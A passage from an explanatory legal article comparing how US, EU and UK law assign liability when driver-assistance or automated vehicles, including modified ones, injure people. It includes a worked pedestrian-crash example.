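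Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, filed a brief supporting Tesla on July 9, the same day as the Chamber. So did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

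The effect of that limit depends on whether the court applies it to Tesla's share of the compensation or to the full loss. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share but about 1.6 times the full loss. A limit of three times Tesla's share would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million, while a limit of three times the full loss would not reduce the award.

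Tesla's objection to punitive damages may be stronger than its objection to liability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that Florida law does not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that met industry standards. It cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court refused to let the family of a driver killed while using Autopilot seek them. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the Chamber's page tracking the case, lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

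### Modified vehicles in US law

A manufacturer is generally liable for its product as sold, not for later changes to it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, limits strict liability to products that reach the user "without substantial change". Lawyers call the resulting defense substantial alteration. The manufacturer has to connect the alteration to the injury, so the crossover's lowered suspension would not help the manufacturer if exemplar tests showed that ride height made no difference.

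Two New York cases show the limits of the defense. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. The state's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for a defective design, even if it could have foreseen the change. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that the maker might still have had a duty to warn users about the danger of removing the guard.

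Other states give more weight to foreseeability. A carmaker knows that body shops fit replacement bumper covers, so a plaintiff could argue that the company should have warned owners about covers that interfere with radar or designed the car to detect a blocked signal. A rewritten driving program is harder to foresee in detail. Even when the car is unaltered, plaintiffs can argue that its design should allow for foreseeable misuse, such as automation complacency, which carmakers know about.

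Whoever made the change can also be liable. A company that sells an add-on or a bumper cover is itself a product maker, and a shop can be negligent in fitting it. Liability is less certain for an unpaid author who publishes a software fork, because strict product liability traditionally applies to commercial sellers.

Modification before the first sale can leave the original manufacturer more exposed to liability. In 2017, a Ford Mustang exploded and severely burned its owner. Roush Performance had supercharged the car before a Ford dealership sold it, and experts never determined the cause of the explosion. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford on July 31, 2026. The jury was allowed to use the *Cassisi* inference, a Florida doctrine that lets jurors infer a defect when a product malfunctions in normal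 use and injures someone. The court focused on weaknesses in Ford's appeal, so the case does not settle how the inference applies to a car that an owner modified years after buying it.

#### The federal ban on disabling safety equipment

Federal law directly prohibits some modifications. Under 49 U.S.C. 30122, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023), manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses may not knowingly disable vehicle equipment installed to meet a federal safety standard.

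The federal ban does not cover people who modify their own vehicles, NHTSA has explained in a letter, but a business must obey it even when the owner asks for the change. According to NHTSA, companies that make aftermarket equipment may not install it if doing so would take a vehicle out of compliance. In an older letter, NHTSA said the ban does not apply to companies that modify their own fleets in their own workshops, although Congress added rental companies to the ban in 2015. State law may still prohibit modifications that the federal ban does not cover.

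The ban also covers only required equipment. NHTSA issued a rule in 2024 to make AEB with pedestrian detection compulsory in new light vehicles, with an original deadline of September 2029. The crossover's maker fitted AEB voluntarily, so a shop that disabled it would probably not violate section 30122. An injured pedestrian could still sue the shop for negligence. The ban does cover brakes, headlights and electronic stability control, because federal standards already require them.

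Owners can usually install an openpilot device themselves, and the ban does not cover installation by the owner. NHTSA is investigating comma under its separate power over safety defects.

#### The SELF DRIVE bill

The "Make inoperative" section of U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would create an exception for manufacturers rather than address such modifications. Manufacturers could temporarily disable or alter controls meant for a human driver while an ADS is engaged and able to do the whole driving task. For example, a carmaker could make the steering wheel unresponsive while the car drives itself. To use the exception, it would need a safety case, a documented argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

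The section would not change the rules for owners or legalize an add-on that turns off AEB. Another part of the bill would require a safety case for an ADS meant to be installed in a car built without an ADS. That requirement could cover a future aftermarket kit at Level 3 or above, but not a Level 2 driver-assistance device. Complying with the bill's safety-case rules would not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims.

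The bill is not law. A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to advance it on February 10, 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). Its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against that draft (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In June, the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement, but its leaders hoped to attach the bill to a larger transportation package (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). By November, lawmakers were looking to 2027 for that package (Davis, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, 2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before its session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

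### The European Union's new product rules

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products. It entered into force in December 2024 but covers only products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it in national law. The 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier products, so they would cover the five-year-old crossover, while the new directive would cover an add-on device that reached the market in 2027.

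The directive expressly defines software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or separately. A manufacturer that still controls the software after the sale can be liable for a defect introduced by an update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies without any commercial activity. The author of a free fork may therefore be exempt, but a company that sells a device running volunteers' code can be liable for defects in that code.

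Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. EU or national safety rules may define a substantial modification. If they don't, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. A dealer who sells used cars after fitting add-ons to them could therefore count as the manufacturer. An owner who modifies his own car for private use does not become its manufacturer. The modifier has a defense if the defect is in a part of the product that the modification did not affect.

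The directive addresses the problem in *Benavides*, where the plaintiffs needed data that the company held. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter if the log is a file only the manufacturer can decode.

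The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The court can also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. This could help someone hit by a car with an end-to-end driving system, because even the system's engineers may be unable to locate the error. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by replaying the raw data.

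A claimant can therefore obtain the penalty for withholding evidence more easily than under the US rule on lost data, because the claimant does not have to prove the company's intent. But the presumption covers only the defect, so if a company withheld a log from a strike in which the driver was pressing the accelerator, the court would still have to decide whether the defect had caused the injury.

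When several companies are liable, each owes the injured person the full amount and can then recover from the others. A third party's contribution, such as the driver's, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her, but her own fault can. A manufacturer in Tesla's position could therefore owe all the compensation and have to pursue the driver for his share, although the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

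### The United Kingdom's insurer-first approach

The UK is not bound by the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 European rules, under which the status of standalone software is unclear. The Law Commission has been reviewing the Act. For self-driving cars, Parliament chose to make the insurer pay the victim first and then pursue others who may be liable.

In England, Wales and Scotland, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the injured person if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can reduce the payment if the injured person was also careless.

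The Act's exception for altered software lets a policy exclude or limit compensation only for an *insured person's* own injuries. It applies if the accident resulted directly from a prohibited software change that the person made or knew about. The same applies if the person failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian but may be able to recover the money from the insured person.

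These insurance provisions have been in force since April 2021. They apply only to vehicles that the government has listed as capable of safely driving themselves, and it does not appear to have listed any. A car with partial automation is outside the Act because a human must monitor it.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will replace the list with an authorization system. Each authorized vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The entity and its responsible manager can commit a crime by withholding or falsifying safety information, which is close to what Cruise admitted in the United States.

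The 2024 Act also provides for incident inspectors with powers to enter premises, seize evidence and demand information. Their job, like the NTSB's, is to find ways to reduce risk, not to assign blame or liability. Most of this system is not yet operating. The government planned to introduce permits for driverless passenger services in spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027.

### One strike under three legal systems

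The crossover case can illustrate these rules. Suppose the speed limit was 25 mph, so the driver was going 10 mph too fast. He fitted the bumper cover himself, after reading the maker's claim that it was compatible with the factory radar. In tests with brake pads as worn as his, an exemplar crossover with the original cover brakes and hits the dummy at 26 mph, while with the new cover it does not brake and hits it at 35 mph.

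The driver's speed mattered too. At 25 mph, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the same pads, he would have hit the woman at about 21 mph, if he hit her at all. Suppose a court values her loss at 1 million in local currency and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the driver, 20 percent to the maker of the bumper cover, 10 percent to the van driver and 20 percent to her.

| | California | Germany | Great Britain |
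|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Often her health insurer, then the driver's liability insurer | The car's liability insurer | The driver's liability insurer |
| What she must prove | The driver's negligence; for the cover maker, a defect or negligence | That the car's operation injured her | The driver's negligence |
| Effect of the modification on that payment | Depends on the policy | Normally none | Normally none |
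| Who can recover from whom | Her health insurer from her award; defendants from one another | The car's insurer from the cover maker, and a limited sum from the owner | The driver's insurer from the cover maker, and sometimes from the driver |

**California.** Suppose the driver has no assets and only the minimum insurance, which pays $30,000 for one injured person. Of her loss, $600,000 is for medical costs and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering. After the 20 percent reduction, she is owed $480,000 and $320,000. California lets her collect the whole $480,000 from any liable defendant, but each one owes only its own share for pain and suffering. If the cover maker and the van driver can pay, she receives:

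480,000 + 80,000 + 40,000 + 30,000 = $630,000

The last three amounts are for pain and suffering, from the cover maker, the van driver and the driver's insurer. If each defendant owed only its own share of all the damages, as is generally the rule in Florida, she would receive $200,000 from the cover maker, $100,000 from the van driver and $30,000 from the driver's insurer, for a total of $330,000.

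She therefore has a strong reason to sue the cover maker, and she has to pay experts to run the exemplar tests. She could also sue the carmaker, arguing that the car should have detected the blocked radar. The carmaker would answer that the owner's alteration caused the failure and that its own cover worked.

**Germany.** National law, not the EU directive, determines what a driver owes. In Germany, the keeper of a car, normally its owner, is liable for injuries from its operation even without negligence, up to €5 million in a case like this. The woman can claim directly from the insurer, whose compulsory cover is far above her loss, and would receive about €800,000 after the reduction for her own fault. She does not have to show whether the radar, the software or the driver failed.

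The insurer can then pursue the cover maker. If the cover reached the market after December 9, 2026, the insurer could use the new rules on disclosure and presumptions. It might also recover money from the owner for an unapproved modification that increased the risk, but German insurance rules generally limit the amount to €5,000.

**Great Britain.** The crossover has only partial automation, so the 2018 Act does not apply and the woman must prove that the driver was negligent, which his speed makes fairly easy. Compulsory insurance for personal injury has no upper limit, and the Road Traffic Act 1988 prevents the insurer from using the vehicle's condition as a reason not to pay her. She would receive about £800,000. The insurer could seek a contribution from the cover maker, and could recover from the driver any sum it had to pay only because the 1988 Act overrode a term of his policy.

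The result would be different if the crossover were a listed Level 3 car and the owner had installed a fork that his policy prohibited. The insurer would have to pay the woman without proof of negligence, and could then try to recover the payment from him. If he had been injured himself, the policy could exclude his claim. The insurer might argue that a car running a fork is no longer the vehicle the government listed, but no court appears to have decided this.

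The control timeline could then determine which law applies. Under the 2018 Act, a vehicle is driving itself only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. If the log showed the driver's foot on the accelerator three seconds before impact, the insurer could argue that he was controlling the car, and the woman would have to prove negligence instead. She would need the pedal data, the software version and the rules for an override, all of which might be in records only the manufacturer could read.
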